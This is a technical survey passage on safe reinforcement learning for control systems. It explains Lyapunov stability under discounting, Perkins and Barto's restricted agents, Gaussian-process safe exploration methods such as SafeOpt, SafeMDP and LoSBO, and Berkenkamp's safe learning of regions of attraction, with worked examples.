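### Value functions and discounting

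Reinforcement learning produces a similar sum as a by-product. Suppose each step has a cost ℓ(x) that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. The *value function* v(x) is the total cost of starting at x and following the policy. The total from x is the cost of the first step plus the total from the next state x′, so

v(x′) = v(x) − ℓ(x)

If the total cost is finite, v falls at each step by exactly that step's cost. Tedrake points out that a Lyapunov function can be easier to find than an optimal value function, because it may fall by any amount.

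Most reinforcement learning discounts later costs by a factor γ, which changes the result. Now v(x) = ℓ(x) + γv(x′), and therefore

v(x′) = (v(x) − ℓ(x)) / γ

The value at the next state is below v(x) only if ℓ(x) > (1 − γ)v(x). A positive cost is no longer enough to make v decrease. The cost of each step must exceed a fixed share of v(x), the total discounted cost from x onward. That share is 1% at γ = 0.99 and 10% at γ = 0.9.

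A discounted cost can stay finite while the state diverges. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, discuss the system x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) with step cost x² + u². The optimal policy stabilises it only if γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.2, the value function is 2.24x² and the optimal action is −0.62x, so the state grows by a factor of 1.38 at every step. The step cost is 1.38x², but it would have to exceed 0.8 × 2.24x² = 1.79x² for the value function to decrease. Costs nearly double at each step, but discounting divides them by five, so letting the state grow has a lower discounted cost than stabilising the system. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) calls policies learned under such heavy discounting myopic.

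Berkenkamp and colleagues state that value functions are Lyapunov functions whenever the cost is positive away from the goal. This is true without discounting, but their policies minimise a discounted cost, so their value functions must also meet the extra condition. Their safety guarantee still holds because the algorithm tests the decrease condition separately. With an unsuitable value function, the algorithm would certify only a small region of attraction or none.

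A policy that fails the condition may still be stable. In *Discounted LQR*, de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) give an example with two states in which the optimal policy is unstable only for γ between 0.02 and 0.12, yet the value function meets the condition only from γ = 0.97 upwards. The example also shows that increasing γ doesn't always help, since at γ = 0 the optimal policy does nothing and the system settles by itself, but at γ = 0.05 the policy acts and destabilises it. For linear systems, de Brusse and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is stable exactly when adding a suitable quadratic term turns the value function into a Lyapunov function.

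Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, treat the discount factor as a parameter the designer can adjust to obtain stability. In the example with the threshold of 1/3, their type of condition guarantees stability only for discount factors above 0.81. Long and colleagues lower this bound to 0.62 by letting v rise at some steps, provided that a weighted average of its next two values is below the current one. Considering more future steps brings the bound closer to 1/3.

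Random systems have a comparable condition. In continuous time, *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) requires the running cost to exceed the discount rate times the value by a fixed proportion, up to an additive constant. The value then tends to fall when it is large, but noise may keep the system from ever settling at the goal.

### Stability and forbidden states

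A system can converge to its goal and still pass through unsafe states on the way. Suppose the state has two coordinates, the goal is the origin, and each step rotates the state a quarter circle counterclockwise around the goal and brings it 10% closer. The squared distance from the goal is a Lyapunov function, and the system converges from every starting state. Suppose also that a state is unsafe if its second coordinate is above 0.5. Starting from the safe state (0.8, 0), the system moves next to (0, 0.72), which is unsafe.

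The remedy is to choose a level set that lies entirely within the allowed states, which here is the disc of radius 0.5 around the goal. A system that starts in the disc can't leave it, so it never enters the forbidden area. The disc excludes some harmless starting states, such as (0.55, 0), whose path never rises above 0.495. If v has long, thin level sets that point towards a forbidden area, the chosen level set can exclude many more of these states.

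This remedy requires v to fall at every step. Long and colleagues' averaged condition is still enough to prove convergence, but the system may leave a level set for a few steps before returning, so the set alone no longer guarantees that the system avoids forbidden states.

Many tasks have no resting point. A delivery robot has to keep moving, and a walking robot never settles into one posture. Even a hovering drone may settle slightly off its target in a steady wind. Tedrake adds an unknown constant push of up to 0.25 in either direction to the continuous cubic system. Its resting point is then no longer at zero, but the system never leaves the interval from −0.82 to 0.82, because at both ends it moves inwards whatever the push. Staying within such bounds is enough for safety alone, and barrier functions are used to prove this weaker property, that a system never enters a forbidden set,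 without proving that it settles anywhere. Some work on cost budgets also uses the term "Lyapunov function" for functions that bound the cost still to come instead of the distance from a goal.

### Perkins and Barto's switching agents

The theorem above covers one fixed policy, but a learning agent keeps changing its policy. Even if the agent chooses only from stable controllers, switching between them can make the system unstable. Suppose one controller moves the state (p, q) to (2q, 0) and another moves it to (0, 2p). Either one, used alone, reaches the origin within two steps. If the agent alternates between them, starting from (0, 1), the state moves to (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and so on, growing without bound.

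Perkins and Barto therefore require every available action to lower the same function v. Let T be a target set and let v be positive outside it. If every permitted action either takes the system into T or lowers v by at least a fixed amount Δ, the system reaches T from a starting state x within v(x)/Δ steps, rounded up. It also never enters a state outside T where v is higher than v(x). These guarantees hold whether the agent is learning, choosing at random or following an old policy, because every permitted action meets the condition.

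Noise often makes it impossible to guarantee a descent. Their second theorem assumes instead that v has an upper limit and that every step has at least some fixed probability of descending. The system then reaches T with probability 1, but without any time limit, and the proof's lower bound on the chance of reaching T within a given number of steps can be far too low. One pendulum agent took a random action on one step in ten, and half of its actions were sure to add the energy it needed, so its chance of descending was at least one in twenty per step. If reaching the target took ten descents in a row, the proof would guarantee only about a one in 10 trillion chance of reaching it in any ten steps. In the experiment, however, that agent's longest learning trial lasted 81 seconds.

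Perkins and Barto tested the approach in simulation on a pendulum and on a robot arm with three joints, each with and without noise. For the noiseless pendulum, v was the additional energy the pendulum needed to swing to the top, and the controllers pushed in the direction of motion. For the arm, they began with a controller that cancels gravity and the arm's inertia, which leaves a simple linear system with a quadratic Lyapunov function. They then modified four other controllers so that the first controller takes over whenever the others would lower v too slowly. Two of the four fold the arm, which makes it easier to swing.

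The table gives results from test trials, in which the agents neither learned nor explored. "Restricted" agents used the Lyapunov-based designs. The "free" pendulum agents used simpler controllers, and the "free" arm agents used the original controllers without the modification.

| Problem and measure (lower is better) | Early average, restricted / free | Final average, restricted / free | Worst trial, restricted / free |
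|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum: seconds to balance | 25.4 / 584 | 21.0 / 18.7 | 35.2 / over 900 |
| Noisy pendulum: seconds not upright, out of 999 | 287 / 925 | 193 / 203 | 635 / 999 |
| Arm: distance and effort cost | 445 / 2,219 | 320 / 284 | 2,412 / 244,510 |
| Noisy arm: the same cost | 458 / 1,168 | 327 / 308 | 2,488 / 244,580 |

The restricted agents did better early on in all four problems, and their lead was even larger in the worst trials, except in the noisy pendulum problem. The early averages for the free arm agents are very uncertain because they depend on a few disastrous trials. By the end, the free agents were ahead in every problem except the noisy pendulum, where the restricted agent had a small lead of borderline statistical significance.

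The pendulum shows why the restriction lowers performance. Pushing in the direction of motion adds little energy when the pendulum is nearly still at the end of a swing. A better policy brakes the pendulum before it stops, losing some energy at first, so that it turns round sooner and spends more time moving fast. The restricted agent could not do this because braking briefly raises v.

A middle design gave the pendulum agent the two energy-adding controllers and two that push constantly in one direction. Its final average of 19.8 seconds was better than the restricted agent's, but some of its test trials still ran out of time, since safe actions help only if the agent takes them. Random exploration made some agents more reliable because it broke up repetitive behaviour. For example, the free agent on the noiseless arm had a worst single cost of 7,920 while exploring, against 244,510 in tests.

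*Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the Lyapunov function into the cost function instead of restricting the actions. It proves that the optimal policy then returns the system to its goal exponentially fast from nearby states. The theorem does not cover the policies that the agent tries before it finds the optimal one, so those may be unsafe.

Perkins and Barto's guarantee holds during learning, but it requires much prior knowledge. The designer has to know the dynamics, find a Lyapunov function and build the controllers by hand. For the arm, cancelling gravity and inertia requires an accurate model of its masses and lengths. Even the free arm agents benefited from this work, because agents with simple constant torques almost never reached the goal in pilot experiments.

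Perkins and Barto acknowledge that if the designer knows the dynamics, the agent could learn in a simulator instead of on the real machine. Learning on the real machine matters most when the designer knows only that the machine belongs to some class of systems. They conjecture that their approach would still work in that case if the controllers could lower the same function on every system in the class.

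## Statistical bounds on actions not yet tried

Perkins and Barto's method requires the designer to know the dynamics. A designer who doesn't can still use the results of actions that turned out to be safe to certify similar actions that the agent has never taken. Much of the work on this idea represents safety by a single unknown function f(x), the safety margin. The input x may be an action, a state or a set of controller settings, and x is safe if f(x) is at least 0. The agent can measure f(x) only by trying x, and each measurement is noisy.

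### Gaussian process regression

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that treats the values of f as random and correlated. Before any data arrive, the value at each point has a normal distribution. A function called the *kernel*, k(x, x′), states how closely the values at two points are related. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is the *length scale*. Two points one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and at three length scales it is only 0.01.

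Suppose the agent has measured the values y at several points. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between those points, and k(x) the list of kernel values between them and a new point x. The model then predicts f(x) with a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x):

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is the noise variance the designer enters into the regression. Many papers write σ both for s(x), the model's uncertainty about f, and for the noise in a single measurement, although the uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate near x and the noise stays the same.

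With one measurement y at x = 0, the formulas reduce to μ(x) = k(x, 0) y / (1 + λ) and s²(x) = 1 − k(x, 0)² / (1 + λ). Take ℓ = 1, λ = 0.01 and a measured margin of 2. At x = 0.5, which the agent has never tried, the model predicts a margin of 1.75 with an uncertainty of 0.48. At x = 2 it predicts 0.27 with an uncertainty of 0.99, so the measurement provides almost no information about the margin there.

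To certify a point, the agent subtracts a multiple β of the uncertainty from the prediction and checks that the result is at least 0. Safety therefore depends heavily on β. With β = 2, the lower bound at 0.5 is 0.79, so the agent may try that point. The bound at 2 is −1.71, so it may not try that one. With β = 6, the bound at 0.5 falls to −1.12, and the agent has to stay closer to where it started.

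### How wide the error bars must be

Two standard deviations cover the true value at one point about 95% of the time, if f really is a random draw from the model. Safe exploration needs more than this. The real system has one fixed function f, and the agent uses the error bars again and again to choose where to go next. The bars therefore have to contain f at every point and after every measurement:

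P( |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β s(x) for every x, after every measurement ) ≥ 1 − δ

A widely used value of β that achieves this is

β = B + 4σ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

The four symbols have the following meanings:

- B is an upper limit on the *norm* of f, a number that measures how large and how wiggly f is, as judged by the kernel.
- σ is the noise level of one measurement, which for Gaussian noise is its standard deviation.
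- γ is the *maximum information gain*, the most that the measurements taken so far could have revealed about f. It equals ½ ln det(I + K/λ) for the most informative choice of points, and for common kernels it grows more slowly than the number of measurements.
- δ is the permitted probability that the bars fail anywhere, ever.

With B = 1, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, β is about 2.6 when γ is 10 and about 5.1 when γ is 100. At γ = 10, cutting the permitted failure probability δ from 1% to 0.01% raises β only from 2.6 to 2.8. Doubling B has a larger effect, raising β by 1.

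The formula assumes that λ is at least 1, which makes s(x) cautious. Under that condition, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) gives a version with √2 in place of 4, so the bars can be narrower. Vignola and colleagues set λ equal to the true noise variance, which removes the noise level from the formula. For one unknown function, their version is B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))), or about 6.6 with the same B and δ and γ = 10. That larger multiplier applies to a smaller s(x), so values of β from different papers are comparable only if λ is the same. In the example with one measurement, their version gives a β of almost exactly 6 for B = 2 and δ = 0.01, so an agent using it could not have tried 0.5.

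B needs more explanation because it is harder to obtain than the rest of the formula. A weighted sum of kernels centred on points xᵢ, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), has squared norm Σ Σ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The norm of a single bump equals its height, so a bump of height 3 has norm 3. A function that rises and falls several times within a length scale has a much larger norm than a smooth one of the same height.

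A limit on the norm also limits the slope. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, use the inequality

|f(x) − f(x′)|² ≤ B² ( k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) )

For the kernel above, the right-hand side is at most (B/ℓ)² times the squared distance, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ. The converse does not hold, because a function with a sharp corner can have a small Lipschitz constant but no finite norm under this kernel. Knowing B therefore requires more prior knowledge than knowing a Lipschitz constant.

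### SafeOpt step by step

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned these bounds into an algorithm, SafeOpt. It looks for the setting with the highest f while never trying one with f below the threshold. The designer supplies a few settings known to be safe, a kernel, a way to calculate β and a Lipschitz constant L. At each round the algorithm has a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) for every setting, and it keeps the tightest bounds found so far. It then takes four steps:

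1. **Safe set.** A setting x′ is certified if some setting x that was already certified has l(x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ 0.
2. **Candidates for the optimum.** These are the certified settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound. Any other certified setting is worse than one the agent already has.
3. **Candidates for expansion.** These are the certified settings where a result as good as u(x) would certify at least one new setting.
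4. **Next trial.** Among all the candidates, the agent tries the one with the widest gap between its bounds, and updates the model with the result.

Suppose the setting is a dial, L is 2, and the starting position, 0.5, has a lower bound of 0.6 and an upper bound of 0.8. A margin of 0.6 cannot fall below zero within a distance of 0.6/2 = 0.3, so every position from 0.2 to 0.8 is certified safe. Position 0.8 has wide bounds, say −0.3 and 1.2. It could be the optimum, because its upper bound of 1.2 exceeds the starting position's lower bound of 0.6. It could also expand the safe set, because a margin of 1.2 would certify positions up to 0.6 further away. The agent tries it, and if the new lower bound is 0.3, the safe set extends to 0.8 + 0.3/2 = 0.95.

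This argument fails at its first step if the assumed Lipschitz constant is too small. If the true constant is 4, the margin at distance 0.3 can be as low as 0.6 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.6, but the agent would still classify that position as safe and try it.

When all the assumptions hold, SafeOpt avoids every unsafe setting with probability at least 1 − δ and finds the best setting that it can reach safely. If a better setting lies beyond a stretch of unsafe ones, SafeOpt will never find it. Sui and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data, film recommendations and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a bad setting could hurt a patient.

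### Tuning a quadrotor

Soon afterwards, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) applied SafeOpt to a robot. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, they used it to tune a small commercial four-rotor drone without a model of its built-in controller. Two numbers, or gains, determined how strongly the drone reacted to its position error and to its speed in one horizontal direction. Each trial was a five-second flight in which the drone had to move one metre sideways, and the score combined tracking error and control effort.

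The team divided the possible gains into 10,000 combinations and deliberately included some that were certain to cause a crash. The starting gains were stable but slow. An ordinary optimiser, which tries the most uncertain combination first, would have begun with an unstable one. The modified SafeOpt began with three flights using gains close to the starting ones, then took larger steps to enlarge the safe set, and finally searched more finely around the best region. In 30 flights, it never tried gains whose score fell below the safety threshold, and it ended with a smooth, fast response.

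The experiment shows that the method can work on a real machine with very little data, though it covers a single tuning problem with only two gains. The threshold applied to the performance score rather than directly to crashes, because the team reasoned that an unstable controller would score badly over five seconds. The team also departed from the theory by fixing β at 2 instead of calculating it and by dropping the Lipschitz constant, which they regarded as one more parameter to tune. Without the constant, they certified gains directly from the model's lower bound.

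### When the agent has to travel

Every flight began afresh, so the drone's next gains could be anywhere in the safe set. A rover has to drive to the next place it wants to measure. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* adapts SafeOpt to this case with an algorithm called SafeMDP. The agent knows where each action leads but does not know which states are safe. A new state has to pass three tests:

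- It is safe, by the same calculation as in SafeOpt.
- The agent can reach it in one action from a state it has already admitted.
- It meets the return rule described earlier, with a certified path back to the admitted states.

The algorithm then picks the most uncertain admitted state that might enlarge the set and goes there by the shortest admitted path. With probability at least 1 − δ it never enters an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, it also finds every state that any algorithm could certify from the same start at the chosen accuracy.

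The team tested SafeMDP on a model of a 120 by 70 metre piece of Mars, at a resolution of one metre. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a limit of 25 degrees. The area had a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover could not leave. Within 525 measurements, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable ground. Without the third test, the rover soon got stuck. Without the safety test, it crossed the crater's rim and attempted an unsafe slope. Random exploration also led it to attempt an unsafe action. A version that always measured the most uncertain safe place, whether or not measuring it might enlarge the safe set, stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

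This experiment did not use the theorem's β either. The proof relies on an older formula, β = 2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ), where t is the number of measurements and the error bars are √β standard deviations wide. For B = 1, γ = 10, t = 10 and δ = 0.01, β is about 990,000 and the error bars are nearly 1,000 standard deviations wide, too wide for a rover to certify any action as safe. The team instead set β to 2, aiming for safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run. They also tuned the length scale and the other model parameters to get both safety and useful exploration. This tuning does no harm in a simulation, but a real rover cannot tune its safety margins before its first drive.

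### A cheaper estimate

Gaussian processes are also slow. The work grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a local average. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, makes these assumptions:

- The number of states is finite and the agent knows where each action leads.
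- The agent starts in states known to be safe.
- The measurement noise has a known level.
- Both the reward and the safety margin have a known Lipschitz constant L.

It does not need B.

The estimate, known as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, is a weighted average of all the measurements taken within a fixed distance b of the state in question. In the simplest version all the weights are equal. Two kinds of error affect such an average. The neighbours' true values may differ from the state's own value by up to L × b, and the noise may not have averaged out. The error bound is the sum of the two:

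L b + (σ/N) √(1 + N) √( 2 ln( (2|S|/δ) √(1 + N) ) )

where N is the number of measurements nearby and |S| is the number of states. In the paper's first experiment there are 400 states, with L = 0.08, b = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05. The bound is then 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It never falls below L × b = 0.08, however much data the agent collects, because averaging over neighbours introduces an error that more data cannot remove.

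The program is fast because it stores running totals for each state, and a new measurement changes the totals only for the few states within distance b. An update therefore takes the same amount of computation after ten thousand measurements as after ten. The tests for safety, reachability and return are close to those of SafeMDP. Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent stays safe throughout. They also prove that after a limited number of steps it follows a policy close to the best one available within the safe set.

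On a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, the new method took 0.79 seconds of computing to explore, compared with 10.73 seconds for an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. The later phase, in which the agent collects reward, took 35.04 seconds with the new method and 75.85 with the older one. The new method had no safety violations and the older one had one. The paper also reports 1,979 certified states for the new method and 674 for the older one, but the grid has only 1,600 cells, and about a sixth of these were unsafe. The first count cannot be right as described, so the claim of "nearly three times as many" safe states is unreliable until the count is corrected, though the timings do not depend on it.

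Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more measurements than a Gaussian process. The saving in computation justifies the extra measurements when computing power is scarce, but not when each measurement brings wear or risk. They also reused the settings from the artificial grid, including L = 0.08, on the Martian terrain. The guarantee covers that terrain only if its slope changes no faster from cell to cell than L allows.

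### Nobody knows B

The teams chose β by hand in the experiments with the quadrotor and the first Mars rover. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of also set β by hand, to 2, 3 or 4. The theorem does not apply when β is chosen this way. The guesses could still be good enough if the theorem is over-cautious, so Fiedler and colleagues measured how often they fail.

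They generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each. When the algorithm calculated β from the theory, they allowed a failure probability of 1%. The table shows the results for β fixed at 2, for three values of B, and for LoSBO, their own alternative. "Worst function" is the share of unsafe runs on the function where that share was highest. Final performance is how far the chosen setting's value is above the safety threshold, as a share of the greatest distance possible.

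| Version | Never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With B = 2.5, the average failure rate over the hundred functions was below 1%. But a user has only one function, and the theorem's 1% limit applies to that function. On the worst function, the failure rate was thirteen times as high. With the correct B there were no violations, which suggests that the theory is sound and somewhat conservative. A wrong length scale also led to unsafe trials, even when B was correct.

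A correct B is hard to find before the first trial. Mathematicians have many ways to express the norm, for example as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation, but Fiedler and colleagues reviewed them and found none that converts ordinary engineering knowledge into a value for B. Several give lower limits on the norm from known values of f, but safety requires an upper limit. Tuning B on the machine does not help either, because the tuning trials would already have to be safe.

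In the table, doubling B from its correct value left two in three runs unable to start, so a designer has little room for caution. This casts some doubt on the quadrotor paper's argument that a designer can usually choose cautious model parameters and make up for them by running extra experiments. A designer who cannot estimate the norm at all also cannot tell whether a given B is cautious.

### Separating safety from the statistics

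LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety test. The designer supplies a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise. After measuring y at x, the algorithm certifies a new setting x′ if

y − E − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ 0

The proof is that the true margin at x is at least y − E and can fall by at most L times the distance from x to x′. In the dial example, a measurement of 0.7 with noise of at most 0.1 leaves a margin of at least 0.6, so with L = 2, every point within 0.3 of x is certified safe. If L and E are correct, the agent is certain to be safe, not just with high probability.

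LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which certified setting to try next. A bad model can therefore waste trials but cannot cause an unsafe one, and the designer can adjust β freely while the machine is running. This is why LoSBO with β = 2 (the last row of the table) explored more boldly than a rigorous SafeOpt could. Fiedler and colleagues have not proved that LoSBO always explores well, and suspect it could fail to do so on some unusual functions. They also describe a variant for problems with more than about three settings, where SafeOpt's grid of candidates becomes too large.

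The comparison in the table favors LoSBO in one respect, because the team calculated L from the test function itself and added 10%, which no user of a real machine could do. An L that is too low would bring back the failure in the dial example, and noise without an upper limit, such as Gaussian noise, breaks the other assumption. The argument for L is that its physical meaning gives engineers an intuition for its size that nobody has for B. An engineer may know that one more degree of blade angle cannot change the load by more than a certain amount, and a colleague can check the claim.

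*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces (2025)* disputes part of this, arguing that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm, so replacing one with the other solves little if both have to be estimated from data. Its algorithm deliberately over-estimates the norm and comes with a proof of safety. *PACSBO (2024)* had already dropped the requirement to know a tight B in advance. Both methods still need some further assumption about the function, because data from safe actions alone can't rule out danger in untried ones.

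*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control (2025)* repeats the objection for control engineering and concludes that nobody can ensure SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on B. Newer theorems still make this assumption. Vignola and colleagues' guarantee assumes a known norm bound of this kind on the difference between the true dynamics and a simulator or earlier model, and they leave the user to specify the bound.

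## Enlarging the region of attraction while learning

SafeOpt and similar methods rely on trials that measure the safety margin directly. No single run can measure stability, because stability concerns every state in a region and all future time. But a run shows where the system went at each step, and Lyapunov's theorem only requires v to fall over one step. An agent can therefore learn a statistical model of the dynamics, calculate how high v might be after the next step, and certify a region where v falls even in that case. Measurements inside the region improve the model, so the agent can then certify a larger region.

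### One unknown number

The cubic system from earlier shows how the region grows. This time the designer does not know the coefficient of the cubic term:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + θ x(t)³

The true θ is still 0.1, but the designer knows only that it lies between 0 and 0.4. With v(x) = x², v falls when 0.9 + θx² is below 1. The agent can therefore certify every state with |x| < √(0.1/θ_max), where θ_max is the largest value of θ it has not ruled out.

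Suppose a sensor measures the next state with an error of at most 0.00625. To estimate θ, the agent subtracts 0.9x from the reading and divides by x³, so the error in θ is at most 0.00625/x³. Suppose also that each reading is exactly right, although the agent cannot detect this.

| Latest measurement | Largest θ still possible | Certified distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.5 |
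| Just inside 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.816 |
| At 0.8 | 0.112 | 0.94 |

The agent is allowed to go to 0.8 only because it has already measured at 0.5. If θ had been 0.4, a system starting at 0.8 would have moved to 0.92, then to 1.15, and never come back.

The agent learns most about θ by measuring at the edge of the region, where the unknown term has its largest effect. At x = 0.1, the error in θ could be as large as 6.25, so the reading would be useless. If the agent keeps measuring at each new edge, the certified distance approaches 0.967 rather than the true limit of 1, because the sensor is not accurate enough to rule out slightly larger values of θ.

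This agent learns quickly because the designer knows the form of the equation, so one measurement gives information about every state. With a Gaussian process, the agent would need more measurements, but the model could also represent errors that the designer has not written into an equation.

### A fixed policy and a wrong model

Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems with Gaussian Processes*, applied this idea to a fixed policy in continuous time. They divided the dynamics under that policy into a known model f and an unknown error g. For a system with one state, v then changes at the rate

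v̇ = v′(x) (f(x) + g(x))

where v′ is the slope of v. This rate depends linearly on g, so a Gaussian process for g also gives a normal distribution for v̇, with standard deviation |v′(x)| s(x). The program calculates an upper confidence bound on v̇ at each point of a grid and finds the largest level set in which every bound is low enough. It then measures the dynamics at the most uncertain state in that set and repeats the calculation.

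The goal has to be an equilibrium of the true dynamics as well as of the model. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that without this assumption one could still hope to prove that the system stays within bounds, but not that it reaches the goal. A pendulum's upright position meets the assumption because it is an equilibrium whatever the pendulum's mass.

In their simulation, the pendulum weighed 0.15 kg, and its motor was too weak to recover from angles beyond 30 degrees. The designer's model was linear, ignored friction and assumed a mass of only 0.10 kg. The starting safe set covered angles up to 5 degrees and speeds up to 10 degrees per second. A region of attraction calculated from the model alone was too large and included states from which the simulated pendulum would fall. After 100 measurements, the learned region lay inside the true one.

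### What the 2017 algorithm needs

A fixed policy limits how far the region can grow. In the 2017 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues let the agent improve its policy as well, and moved to discrete time so that it only has to measure states, not their rates of change. The designer supplies:

- an approximate model h of the dynamics, which differs from the true f by an unknown error g;
- a Lyapunov function v;
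- a starting policy that stabilises the system on some small set around the goal;
- Lipschitz constants L_f for the dynamics, L_π for every policy the agent may use, and L_v for v;
- a well-calibrated statistical model, which predicts the next state as μ(x, u) with uncertainty s(x, u).

As before, the error bars must hold everywhere and after every measurement with probability at least 1 − δ. Here they extend β s(x, u) on either side of the prediction. The safety guarantee works with any statistical model that meets this condition. The agent must also observe the full state, so a camera that shows a pendulum's angle but not its speed would not be enough.

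The designer can often get the starting policy from the approximate model, because most models are accurate near the goal and get worse further away. For the same reason, this policy may be unsafe outside its small set.

### One round of learning

The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Adjust the policy π to lower its expected cost under the current model.
2. For states x on a grid, calculate an upper bound on v after the next step: w(x, u) = v(μ(x, u)) + L_v β s(x, u).
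3. Check whether w(x, π(x)) < v(x) − M, where M is a safety margin for the states between grid points.
4. Find the largest c for which every grid state in the level set V(c) passes the check.
5. Among the states in V(c) and the available actions, find the pairs with w(x, u) ≤ c, and choose the one whose outcome is most uncertain.
6. Drive the system to that state, take the action and measure the next state.
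7. Update the model with the measurement.

Under the policy, v must fall at every state in the level set, but an exploratory action may raise v as long as the system stays in the level set, because the policy can then bring v back down.

Suppose the agent can add an action u of up to 0.02 in either direction to the cubic system. It knows only that θ is at most 0.4, and its starting policy is to do nothing. At x = 0.3 it can safely push outwards at full strength, even though v may rise slightly. At x = 0.49 the system could move to 0.488 without any action, so the agent may push it outwards by at most 0.012.

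Improving the policy can enlarge the region without any new data. If the agent pushes back towards zero with u = −0.1x, up to the limit of 0.02, the certified distance increases from 0.5 to 0.58. The true region of attraction also grows, from 1 to 1.09. Whether a state is safe therefore depends on the policy as well as the dynamics.

### The states between grid points

A computer can't check infinitely many states, so the program checks a grid and uses the Lipschitz constants for the states in between. Let τ be the greatest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. Over that distance, v(x) changes by at most L_v τ. The policy's action changes by at most L_π τ, so the state-action pair moves by at most (1 + L_π) τ. The next state then changes by at most L_f (1 + L_π) τ, and v at the next state by L_v times as much. The sum is the margin:

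M = ( L_v L_f (1 + L_π) + L_v ) τ

The cubic system shows how much caution this adds. Suppose the designer knows that θ is 0.1 and that the agent does nothing. Between −1 and 1, L_v is 2 and L_f is 1.2, so M is 4.4τ. With 1,000 evenly spaced grid points, states at distances between 0.15 and 0.99 from the goal pass the check. With 100 points, only those between 0.59 and 0.81 pass, and with 80 points none do. A margin of 0.4τ would be enough, because the actual drop in v never changes faster than 0.4 per unit of distance. The formula gives a larger margin because it adds up separate worst cases.

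States close to the goal can never pass the check. A grid state within τ of the goal has a v of at most L_v τ, which is less than M, so v would have to fall below zero to pass. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore treat the starting set as safe without checking it. Their theory does this only for the starting policy's actions, so a new policy that acts differently near the goal needs a separate argument there. The starting set must also cover all the states near the goal that can't pass. In the example with 100 grid points, it would have to reach 0.59.

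### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 2 covers one policy at one time. If every grid state in V(c) passes the check, then with probability at least 1 − δ

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x) for every x in V(c) except the goal

including the states between grid points. V(c) then lies inside the policy's region of attraction.

Theorem 3 extends this to the whole learning process. Let π_n be the policy after n rounds, c_n its certified level and R(π_n) its true region of attraction. Then

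P( V(c_n) ⊆ R(π_n) for every n ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability does not get worse with more rounds, because δ is only the chance that the model's error bars are wrong.

Theorem 4 adds a guarantee about exploration. It assumes a known bound B on the norm of the model error g, and uses the β that follows from that bound. Let S_n be the set of state-action pairs that the agent may try. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of the following hold together:

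- V(c_n) ⊆ R(π_n), so each certified region is safe under its policy.
- f(x, u) ∈ R(π_n) for every pair in S_n, so no permitted experiment takes the system out of the region.
- After a finite number of measurements n\*, S_n contains every pair that an ideal explorer could certify. At no time does it contain a pair that such an explorer could not certify even with perfect measurements.

The ideal explorer has the same starting set, Lyapunov function v and Lipschitz constants as the agent, and can learn v at the next state to within ε wherever it can safely go. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent finds the whole region of attraction, because even the ideal explorer will certify only a small part of that region if the level sets of v match its shape poorly.

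The number of measurements n\* is the smallest that satisfies

n\* / (β² γ) ≥ C q L_v² (N + 1) / ε²

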